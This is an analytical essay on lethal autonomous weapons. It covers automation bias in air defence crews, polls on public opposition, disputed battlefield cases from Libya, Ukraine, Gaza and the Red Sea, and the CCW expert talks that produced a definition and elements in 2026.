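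The advice in the aircraft task was also wrong half the time. Real systems are usually right, which may make their rare mistakes more dangerous. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The aircraft experiments tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether someone supervising an automatic weapon would stop it in time, which was the problem when a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18. Participants also worked alone and in safety, whereas a crew has orders, colleagues and perhaps an incoming missile to deal with. In their CSET report on Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues note that stress, workload and lack of time can either increase or reduce automation bias, so combat does not necessarily make it worse.

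### How wording changes opinion

Researchers have also surveyed the public on whether they want such weapons at all. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) found that most Americans opposed them, and that opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops.

The best-known international poll, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), found 61 per cent opposed to the use of autonomous weapons, 22 per cent in support and 17 per cent unsure. In a similar poll in January 2017, 56 per cent were opposed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the later poll, so it had an interest in how people read the results. Human Rights Watch (2019) announced that more than three in five people opposed the "development" of the weapons, although Ipsos reported opposition to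 their use. Someone could oppose using a weapon and still want their country to develop it as a deterrent.

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how far opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the question asked. Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added conditions that gave people reasons for using the weapons. Support rose when he told people the weapons would protect American forces, as a student newspaper reported after one of his lectures (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

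Carpenter criticised this approach on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2016). Horowitz replied there, denying that his study was "biased in favor of killer robots". He argued that a simple question about autonomous weapons mixes up attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons, since a pacifist would oppose them whoever or whatever chose the target. Both kinds of question are useful, because Carpenter's shows what people think before they hear any arguments and Horowitz's shows how easily a government might change their minds.

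Public support for military AI also depends on what adversaries do. A 2018 survey cited in *Adopting AI* (2023) found that 30 per cent of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, but 45 per cent supported it if adversaries were developing similar weapons. A norm based on public opposition would be fragile if many people oppose a weapon only as long as others don't have it.

Most experiments of this kind used American participants, and many described the enemy as terrorists. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues therefore ran one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the experiment. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four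 countries, though support was higher in China than in the other three.

### Accidents and blame

None of the studies described here told participants about a real accident, such as the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns, and then measured whether their opinions changed. Warning participants that a weapon might hit the wrong target does not test the same thing. The studies therefore provide no evidence that accounts of real accidents turn people against autonomous weapons. A test would need more than one version of the story, because people who read that the Vincennes crew misreported correct data might draw the opposite conclusion from people who read that the ship's displays were confusing.

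There is also little evidence about whom people blame when a weapon makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment, examined whether concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity affect support for autonomous weapons. But worrying that nobody would be responsible is different from judging who was at fault in a particular case.

Car accidents offer a rough comparison. Kahn and colleagues observe in the CSET report that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for crashes but often blame the software when the car was driving itself. Soldiers who expected the same treatment might take less care, which worries some critics cited by the Australian Army Research Centre.

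Psychological research cited in the West Point study also found that people blame someone less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by an action. An operator who fails to stop an automatic launch might therefore be blamed less than one who presses the button. The US Army's inquiry into the loss of the F/A-18 nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile.

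## Battlefield cases since 2020 as possible precedents

In 2012 campaigners began calling for a ban on future autonomous weapons, which had no known victims at the time. Since 2020 officials, researchers and journalists have pointed to several possible cases in Libya and Ukraine. Air defence crews, including one on an American cruiser with the same Aegis system as the USS Vincennes, also made new mistakes in this period. A case is useful as a precedent only if people know what happened and agree on what kind of case it was.

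### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government of Libya, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reproduces part of a UN expert panel's report on the fighting from a year later. The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

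This falls short of reporting an autonomous attack. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit what. The panel also wrote that the drones had "remotely engaged" the troops, which suggests an operator, and a weapon that can attack without a data link may still have had one that day. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from West Point's Lieber Institute, points out that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. The phrase "these suffered significant casualties" seems to suggest deaths, and The Verge, a technology news site, applied it to Haftar's forces. But "these" may refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which the panel mentioned just before the phrase, and the rest of the sentence is about how their crews used them.

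STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report became news, its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements could be true if the software only follows a person an operator has already marked. The company had an interest in making both, first to sell the drone and then to defend its reputation.

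Outsiders could not establish whether the Kargu-2 had been used autonomously. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that it could be used that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, so it was hard to tell which weapon had caused which casualties. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets, but he conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is steering it.

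Kallenborn did much to make the case known as a first, but he qualified the claim. According to GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, he wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on artificial intelligence. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) also added "if confirmed". The claim depended on an autonomous attack, a death and the use of machine learning, but headlines replaced all three conditions with "may". The machine learning condition matters because older weapons, including landmines, also attack without a person choosing the target.

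### Loitering munitions

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The term describes how a weapon flies, not who or what selects the target. With many loitering munitions, an operator watches the camera feed and decides. The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar design from the 1980s, can wait up to nine hours for a radar to switch on and then attack it without an operator's decision. The UN panel used "loitering munitions" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" almost interchangeably, which is partly why experts disagreed about what the panel had found.

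A radar signal is a narrow criterion for choosing targets. Kallenborn remarked that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier. The move from radar signals to camera images therefore matters more than the drone's ability to circle.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts, who had studied air defence in 2021, looked at open sources on these weapons and at their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers usually promise that an operator approves each attack, but Bode and Watts argued that some of the weapons may be technically able to attack without that approval. They were also concerned about attacks on people and in towns, and saw a risk that such uses would become normal. Like their study of air defence, this one relied on material that shows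 a weapon's capabilities more clearly than how soldiers use it. But the campaign accepted the Phalanx gun because it attacks munitions in fairly controlled surroundings, and those reasons do not apply to a drone searching for people to attack in a town.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine that people call AI-guided use terminal guidance. An operator finds a target and marks it on the video feed. The software then follows the mark and steers the drone towards it, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the drone finishes the attack by itself. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider article from August 2026, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said that all systems then deployed on the battlefield kept a human in the loop to a considerable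 degree. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person selected the target, even if nobody could call off the attack in its last seconds.

Terminal guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for one hit falls from about seven to between one and two. One company sells a guidance module for 50 to 100 dollars. The higher hit rate fits Bode and Huelss's theory that armed forces adopt autonomy because it works. Autonomy was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and produced about two million drones of all kinds.

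Some attacks are harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft at air bases. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People chose the bases and planned the routes, but software may have selected the individual aircraft.

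An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a method that clearly crosses the line into autonomous targeting, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and the drone then searches for and identifies a target on its own. He thought operators would still be needed, because a drone that goes wrong on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or its own side.

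### Drones that selected their own targets

The earliest claim of this kind from Ukraine concerns a test near Bakhmut in 2024. In 2026, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this the most concrete confirmation yet of a killing that a machine decided on, "if true", and describes the test as a one-off. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word. The CSIS report that The Decoder summarised in April 2026 found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield. The two accounts are compatible if a single test does not count as deployment.

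The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had sent a small winged drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and other outlets summarised his findings. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone's onboard software was meant to choose the exact target near the station, probably a propane tank.

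The drones in this attack gave off no radio signals and their wrecks had no antennas, so it is very unlikely that a pilot was steering them. A drone following a preset route would not need an antenna either, but according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a detailed Romanian version of the Times report, it would also not need the small Nvidia computer that investigators found. However, the computer also held images of the terrain that helped the drone stay on course, so navigation alone could explain its presence. The best evidence of autonomous targeting is the unencrypted code, which Ukrainian officials say showed what kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

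Nvidia confirmed only that the computer in the newspaper's photographs was one of its products. The photographs apparently showed unexploded drones, not the one that killed three people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) also reports that the analysed code came from chips in unexploded drones, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered a module from the fatal attack as well. The Ukrainian account is plausible and detailed, but it comes from one side in the war.

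Even if that account is right, the software did not select the three victims. It was searching for a tank when the weapon hit a wall, and a missile following a preset route could have hit the same wall. The case shows that a state used an autonomous weapon in a city and killed civilians, but not that a machine misidentified civilians as fighters. Russian operators also chose the petrol station. If it was a civilian object, attacking it was unlawful whether a person or a program selected the tank.

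Descriptions of the case quickly became broader than the evidence. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) left out the word "civilian" and reported the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), counted it among the first confirmed killings in war by an AI system operating without human supervision. That description is wrong if one counts the Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003.

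Ukraine did not respond to such weapons by renouncing them. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He added that it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for a norm in such a justification. If there is one here, it seems to protect civilians rather than to forbid autonomous attacks, because Fedorov defended the choice of targets and not the lack of an operator. Earlier, while he was first deputy prime minister, he had said, "We need to develop and buy more autonomous drones," according to a press article copied by the AI Incident Database. A Ukrainian outlet has since asked whether the country owes anyone an explanation at all, in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield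 AI?*

### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the Israeli intelligence officers the magazine interviewed said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

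Even if the magazine's account is correct, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. It produced names, an officer approved them, and other people planned and carried out the bombing. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it, even if the officer gave each name little thought.

Lavender still mattered to the debate on human control, because officers who approved names by reflex would repeat the Patriot crews' problem in attacks on people. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming. An intelligence officer who decided in 20 seconds was under no such threat, so an army could require a longer check. The case is therefore a better argument than Patriot for a rule about how carefully people must review a recommendation, but a poor argument for a ban on autonomous weapons.

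Whether officers generally trusted such programs too much is less clear, given the wariness that Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross found among Israeli military personnel.

### The USS Gettysburg and the USS Vincennes

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target after both airmen had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025). The navy published its investigation in December 2025, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes it in detail.

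The table sets the findings beside those of 1988.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A gun battle with Iranian boats | Drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi rebels, hours after American strikes on them |
| Mistaken identity | An airliner taken for an F-14 | Friendly jets taken for anti-ship missiles |
| Friend-or-foe equipment | Worked, but probably picked up another aircraft's code | Faulty, and the sailors on duty did not know |
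| Other data | Correct altitude, which the crew misreported | Earlier failures of the data link, and reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots |
| Warnings within the navy | Someone suggested that it was an airliner | The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |
| Decision | The captain, with an admiral's agreement | The captain |
| Official judgement | The captain acted reasonably | The decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" |
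| Deaths | 290 | None |

In both cases, a captain under attack misunderstood the situation when he decided to fire, and his team did not correct him. Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon in 1988, and the navy's repeated references to the captain's "decision" in 2024 suggest that it was not then either.

The causes were less alike. In 1988 the Vincennes crew reported a descent that their equipment had not shown. In 2024 the Gettysburg's equipment was failing, and the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that it was working. The 2024 case is closer to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, when a Patriot crew took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of danger. It also complicates Kahn and colleagues' contrast between a trusting army and a more sceptical navy, because nobody had told the sailors on duty that night about the fault, whatever they had learned in training.

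According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the naval intelligence blog Station HYPO, one operator on the Gettysburg correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. On the Vincennes, by contrast, a false report spread because a sailor kept repeating it aloud. If the blog is right, a rule that crews should trust the computer over their colleagues would not have helped the Gettysburg.

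The navy explained the accident in more than one way. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion, but did not list equipment as a cause. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Officers told reporters, however, that the identification fault also affected other ships, and that the navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident. The navy also started 15 training initiatives. As in 1988, the remedies were better equipment and training, with no reported limit on what the weapon may do by itself.

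The navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly. It had relieved him of command in January 2025, whereas the officers who reviewed the Vincennes case defended Captain Rogers. The navy may have come to expect more of captains. It may also have been responding to the evidence, since the investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain could have understood and reduced the equipment problems in advance. Two cases 36 years apart are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Neither The War Zone nor Marine Corps Times mentions the Vincennes in its account of the investigation, although the Gettysburg is the same type of cruiser and its crew made a similar mistake.

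### Other air defence errors since 2024

On 25 December 2024, three days after the Gettysburg fired, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the plane. Of the recent cases, this one most resembles the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, because its victims were civilians. But no record of what the missile crew saw and did has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether automation played any part.

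On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots at the Borris firing range shot at what they took to be a drone, possibly while an airliner was passing overhead. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri* reports that the soldiers first said they fired about ten minutes after an airliner had flown over at 2,800 metres. Witnesses contradicted them, and the defence minister ordered a new report. In that report, the army conceded that the soldiers had fired earlier than they first said and that it could not rule out that the airliner was passing at the time. Nothing in this account suggests that a computer chose the target.

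On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Early statements blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which made the losses look like a repeat of the Patriot shootdowns. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, described later reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace, though officials had not confirmed this when he wrote. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. If a pilot did fire the missiles, the case belongs with Schmitt's example of the American helicopters in 1994, as evidence that people also misidentify aircraft when no automated system is involved.

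### Who cites the cases, and with what effect

| Case | What is established | Who cites it, and for what | Known change in a state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | A UN panel reported the use of the Kargu-2, but nobody has proved an autonomous attack | Kallenborn, to show how hard oversight will be | None |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | Only a manufacturer's claim | Journalists, as a possible first killing | None |
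| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Three deaths, with strong but one-sided evidence of autonomous targeting | Ukrainian commanders, as a warning about machines that decide to attack | None |
| Lavender | The program exists, but Israel disputes what it did | Critics, for stricter human review of targets | None |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew misidentified friendly jets while equipment was failing | The US Navy, for better training and software | None on autonomy |
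| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | Russian missiles exploded near the airliner | No known use in arguments about autonomy | None |
| Borris, 2025 | Soldiers may have fired as an airliner passed | No known use in arguments about autonomy | None |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Friendly fire, probably from a fighter | No known use in arguments about autonomy | None |

Others may have cited these cases in speeches or private talks, so "none" means only that no effect is publicly known. Several cases are also too recent for governments to have changed policy in response.

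People also draw opposite rules from the same case. Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, responded to the Libya story by calling for less argument over labels and more attention to what a weapon does. She saw growing support for a ban on systems that identify, select and attack targets autonomously. After Zaporizhzhia, opponents of autonomous weapons repeated that such drones might not distinguish civilians from fighters. But Antena 3 also reports the view that armies should one day be required to put artificial intelligence in their weapons, because an ordinary shell has no means of checking what it will hit.

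Zaporizhzhia may affect norms more through what was done there than through arguments about it. In August 2021 the Red Cross told the Geneva expert group that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It recommended a ban on using them against people and strict limits on the rest, and considered these proposals "in line with current military practice". A drone that looks for propane tanks in a city, with nobody able to stop it, departs from nearly every part of that description. If other states do the same, the Red Cross will no longer be able to say that its proposals match what armies already do.

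### Why autonomy is hard to prove

To show that a weapon acted autonomously, an investigator must establish that it could select targets by itself, that this function was switched on, and that the software, not a person, selected the target. Brochures or wreckage may establish the first point. The other two usually require the weapon's settings, its software and a record of what the operator did, which the armed force that used it normally keeps secret. In Libya, the evidence established at most the first point. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned more because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the data. If the Russians encrypt it in future, investigators may be able to identify only an inexpensive, commercially available computer.

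Those who know how a weapon was used have reasons to keep quiet or to exaggerate. An army that uses an autonomous weapon may want to hide its methods or avoid blame, while the country under attack has an interest in publicising them. A manufacturer may boast of autonomy to buyers and deny it after a scandal. The Gettysburg investigation was unusually open, but the navy still blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

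The Vincennes case became useful to both sides because, within weeks, investigators published the aircraft's recorded altitude and speed and the times of the crew's actions. Schmitt and his opponents could disagree about what the case meant while relying on the same figures. Nobody has published a comparable record for Libya, Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia, so a government that dislikes a conclusion drawn from one of those cases can dispute the facts.

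## From the General Assembly to the Geneva Review Conference, 2021 to 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference every five years. The December 2021 conference could have ordered negotiations on autonomous weapons, but it only extended the expert talks in Geneva. Over the next five years, supporters of a treaty took their case to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the Geneva experts agreed for the first time on what an autonomous weapon is. The November 2026 conference gave the experts two years to write an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding.

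### From Geneva to New York

In 2021 the conference could order negotiations only by consensus, and the governments that had opposed a treaty throughout the talks still opposed one. Russia considered existing law sufficient, and the United States had just proposed a non-binding code of conduct. The conference therefore asked the Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus, which could mean a treaty, a code or very little. The group (GGE on LAWS, 2022) reported that it opened its first session on 7 March 2022, met informally from 9 to 11 March, and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July.

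In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group of experts the clearer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" in time for the 2026 conference. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate.

Campaigners and sympathetic governments meanwhile looked for forums where no single country could block them. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states, which called for a binding treaty. Caribbean governments repeated the call that September, as did West African governments in April 2024. These meetings could not bind other countries, but they gave governments without large arms industries a common position to take to the UN in New York.

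The General Assembly decides by vote, and its resolutions do not bind states. Disarmament resolutions go first to the First Committee, which includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Russia, India, Belarus, Mali, Niger |
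| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Normally votes in December | United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, North Korea |

The figures for 2026 come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the states that abstained. It reports that the vote took place in the General Assembly, but the Red Cross says it was in the First Committee. On 21 November the Red Cross was still citing the committee's vote, according to Anews.

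Support for the resolutions hardly changed as their demands increased. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, and 92 per cent of the states that took part in the committee's vote supported it. But the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two.

Governments can easily vote for a resolution in New York, however, because it creates no obligation. Willingness to negotiate in Geneva is a stricter measure of support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

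### The definition of September 2026

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after suspending the last day's meeting and agreeing to "stop the clock" so they could finish that evening.

The previous winter's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The agreed version, in paragraph 25 of the report, defines such a system by what it "is capable of". In a transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained that only a system's capability matters. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on what a system was designed for or on its main function.

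On this reading, a ship's gun that can fire automatically is an autonomous weapon even while its crew is firing it by hand. The Kargu-2 drone in Libya would qualify if it could choose its own targets, whether or not it did so in March 2020. This makes it easier to prove that a weapon is autonomous, but no easier to prove that a particular attack was.

Some delegations objected to the word "lethal", arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon's use and not a characteristic of the weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair's 2025 compromise kept the word but added that a system that can kill still counts when it is used only to destroy objects or to injure.

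The definition also has an exception that seems to cover weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch put on record that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to attack, it still counts as an autonomous weapon.

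This explanation is clearer than the similar exception for "semi-autonomous" weapons in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It still leaves hard cases unresolved, such as a formation that drives into a town and mixes with other traffic before the weapon arrives. A government could also later dispute the explanation, since it is the chair's account of what the group understood.

### Control and human judgment

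The chair presented the agreed elements a week later, at a meeting to prepare the review conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. They also specify that people may exercise that control and judgment "directly or indirectly", as the Italian delegate put it.

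This was a concession by the United States, which in 2018 had rejected the word "control" and wanted only "appropriate levels of human judgment". In September 2026 its delegate praised the group for explaining why both control and judgment are necessary. The order of the words may matter. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "human control and judgment", but the American and Turkish delegates spoke of "control and human judgment". In the delegates' phrase only the judgment is clearly human, so a government could argue that a safeguard built into the weapon counts as control.

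The requirement is also weaker than meaningful human control over each attack, the standard that Article 36 proposed in 2013, because it covers only the control that the law already requires. Article 36's standard would rule out leaving a ship's gun in automatic mode all night under an air route. Under the 2026 elements, the captain could argue that he had exercised control indirectly, by judging the risk to civilians beforehand and setting limits on the gun's targets. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the existing duty to take precautions, which governments interpret differently.

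Turkey read the elements most narrowly. Its delegate said on the last day that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not call for constant, direct control of a weapon. She added that the word "must" in the elements reflects only obligations that each state already has. One paragraph that uses "must" concerns legal reviews of weapons. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to conduct such reviews, but Turkey has not joined it, so by this reasoning the paragraph gives Turkey no new duty.

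The prohibitions are narrow too. Human Rights Watch describes them as restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. A weapon that nobody can aim at a military target is already unlawful, whether or not it is autonomous, so the prohibitions mostly restate existing law. Other elements deal with accountability and reducing risks at various stages of a weapon's life. According to in den Bosch, the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. If states took this requirement seriously, crews would learn when a computer tends to be wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had not learned.

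### What the experts removed

On the final day of the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but they shortened it. Three days later, Human Rights Watch listed the deletions and held Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table lists the deletions alongside problems from earlier cases and debates.

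| Removed from the draft | A problem it bears on |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | The Vincennes displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Predictability and reliability | Patriot computers misclassified aircraft in tests and again in Iraq |
| Explainability | A Patriot crew could not tell from the screen whether a missile was real |
| Traceability | Investigators can seldom show whether a person or a program selected a target |
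| Ethical considerations | The argument that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity |
| International law other than humanitarian law | The use of such weapons outside war, for example by police |

The loss of design and development may be less complete than this suggests, because in den Bosch still described measures for several stages of a weapon's life. The loss of traceability is more serious, because without records of what a weapon's software did, outsiders cannot check whether a state followed any of the other rules.

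The United States delegate explained the gaps differently, saying the group had run out of time on some subjects, such as when to review a weapon again after someone has modified it. Both explanations can be true, since a shortage of time helps a government that wants a paragraph removed. France also regretted the lack of provisions on modified systems. It mentioned testing, the practical side of accountability, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission as further subjects for experts.

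### Accidents and air defence

In den Bosch did not mention the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns or any other accident when he presented the report, and neither did the delegates of Russia, the United States, Britain, Austria, India or France in their replies. The risk measures deal with accidents more directly than the other elements do, but nothing in these speeches suggests that a particular accident inspired them.

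The chair also announced no exemption for existing air defences. The definition depends on capability, so Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun all seem to fall within it. A state may use them lawfully if it exercises enough control. This is more honest than the old British definition, which left such weapons out, but it gives every navy with an automatic gun a reason to resist a strict rule on control.

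Turkey came closest to asking for an exemption. It stated for the record that one of the sub-paragraphs on control did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". A gun that defends its own ship would fit that description. So would the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado, since its crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

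### Voluntary declarations and summits

Governments that did not want a treaty could also show that they took the subject seriously by endorsing non-binding statements. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where more than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint", but China did not. The United States also announced its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023 and invited other governments to join.

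These texts do not need consensus, so a state that dislikes them can stay away without blocking them. They can therefore be more specific than anything Russia must also accept. The American declaration, for example, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The texts also cover military uses of artificial intelligence that are not weapons, such as programs like Lavender that recommend targets.

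But their wording on human control is weak. Bode quotes the American declaration's aim that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI, and the call to action's reference to "human oversight". A senior official can oversee a weapons programme well even if the soldier at the console has no time to question what the system recommends. Bode considers an explicit commitment to human control a soft legal norm, meaning one that states have accepted in voluntary texts, but concludes that its substance is still unclear.

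The experts' elements of September 2026 are not binding either, but they differ from the declarations in who agreed to them. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States are all parties to the CCW, and none of them blocked the text. The American declaration shows only what its supporters think, and Russia is not one of them.

### What each side wanted

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It agreed that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose the form. This position has some merit, because a gun with seconds to stop a missile needs a different kind of control from a drone searching a town, and a single standard would suit at least one of them badly. But if every state may choose its own form of control, states have little basis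 for criticising each other's choices, even over an attack like the one Ukraine had reported in Zaporizhzhia two months earlier.

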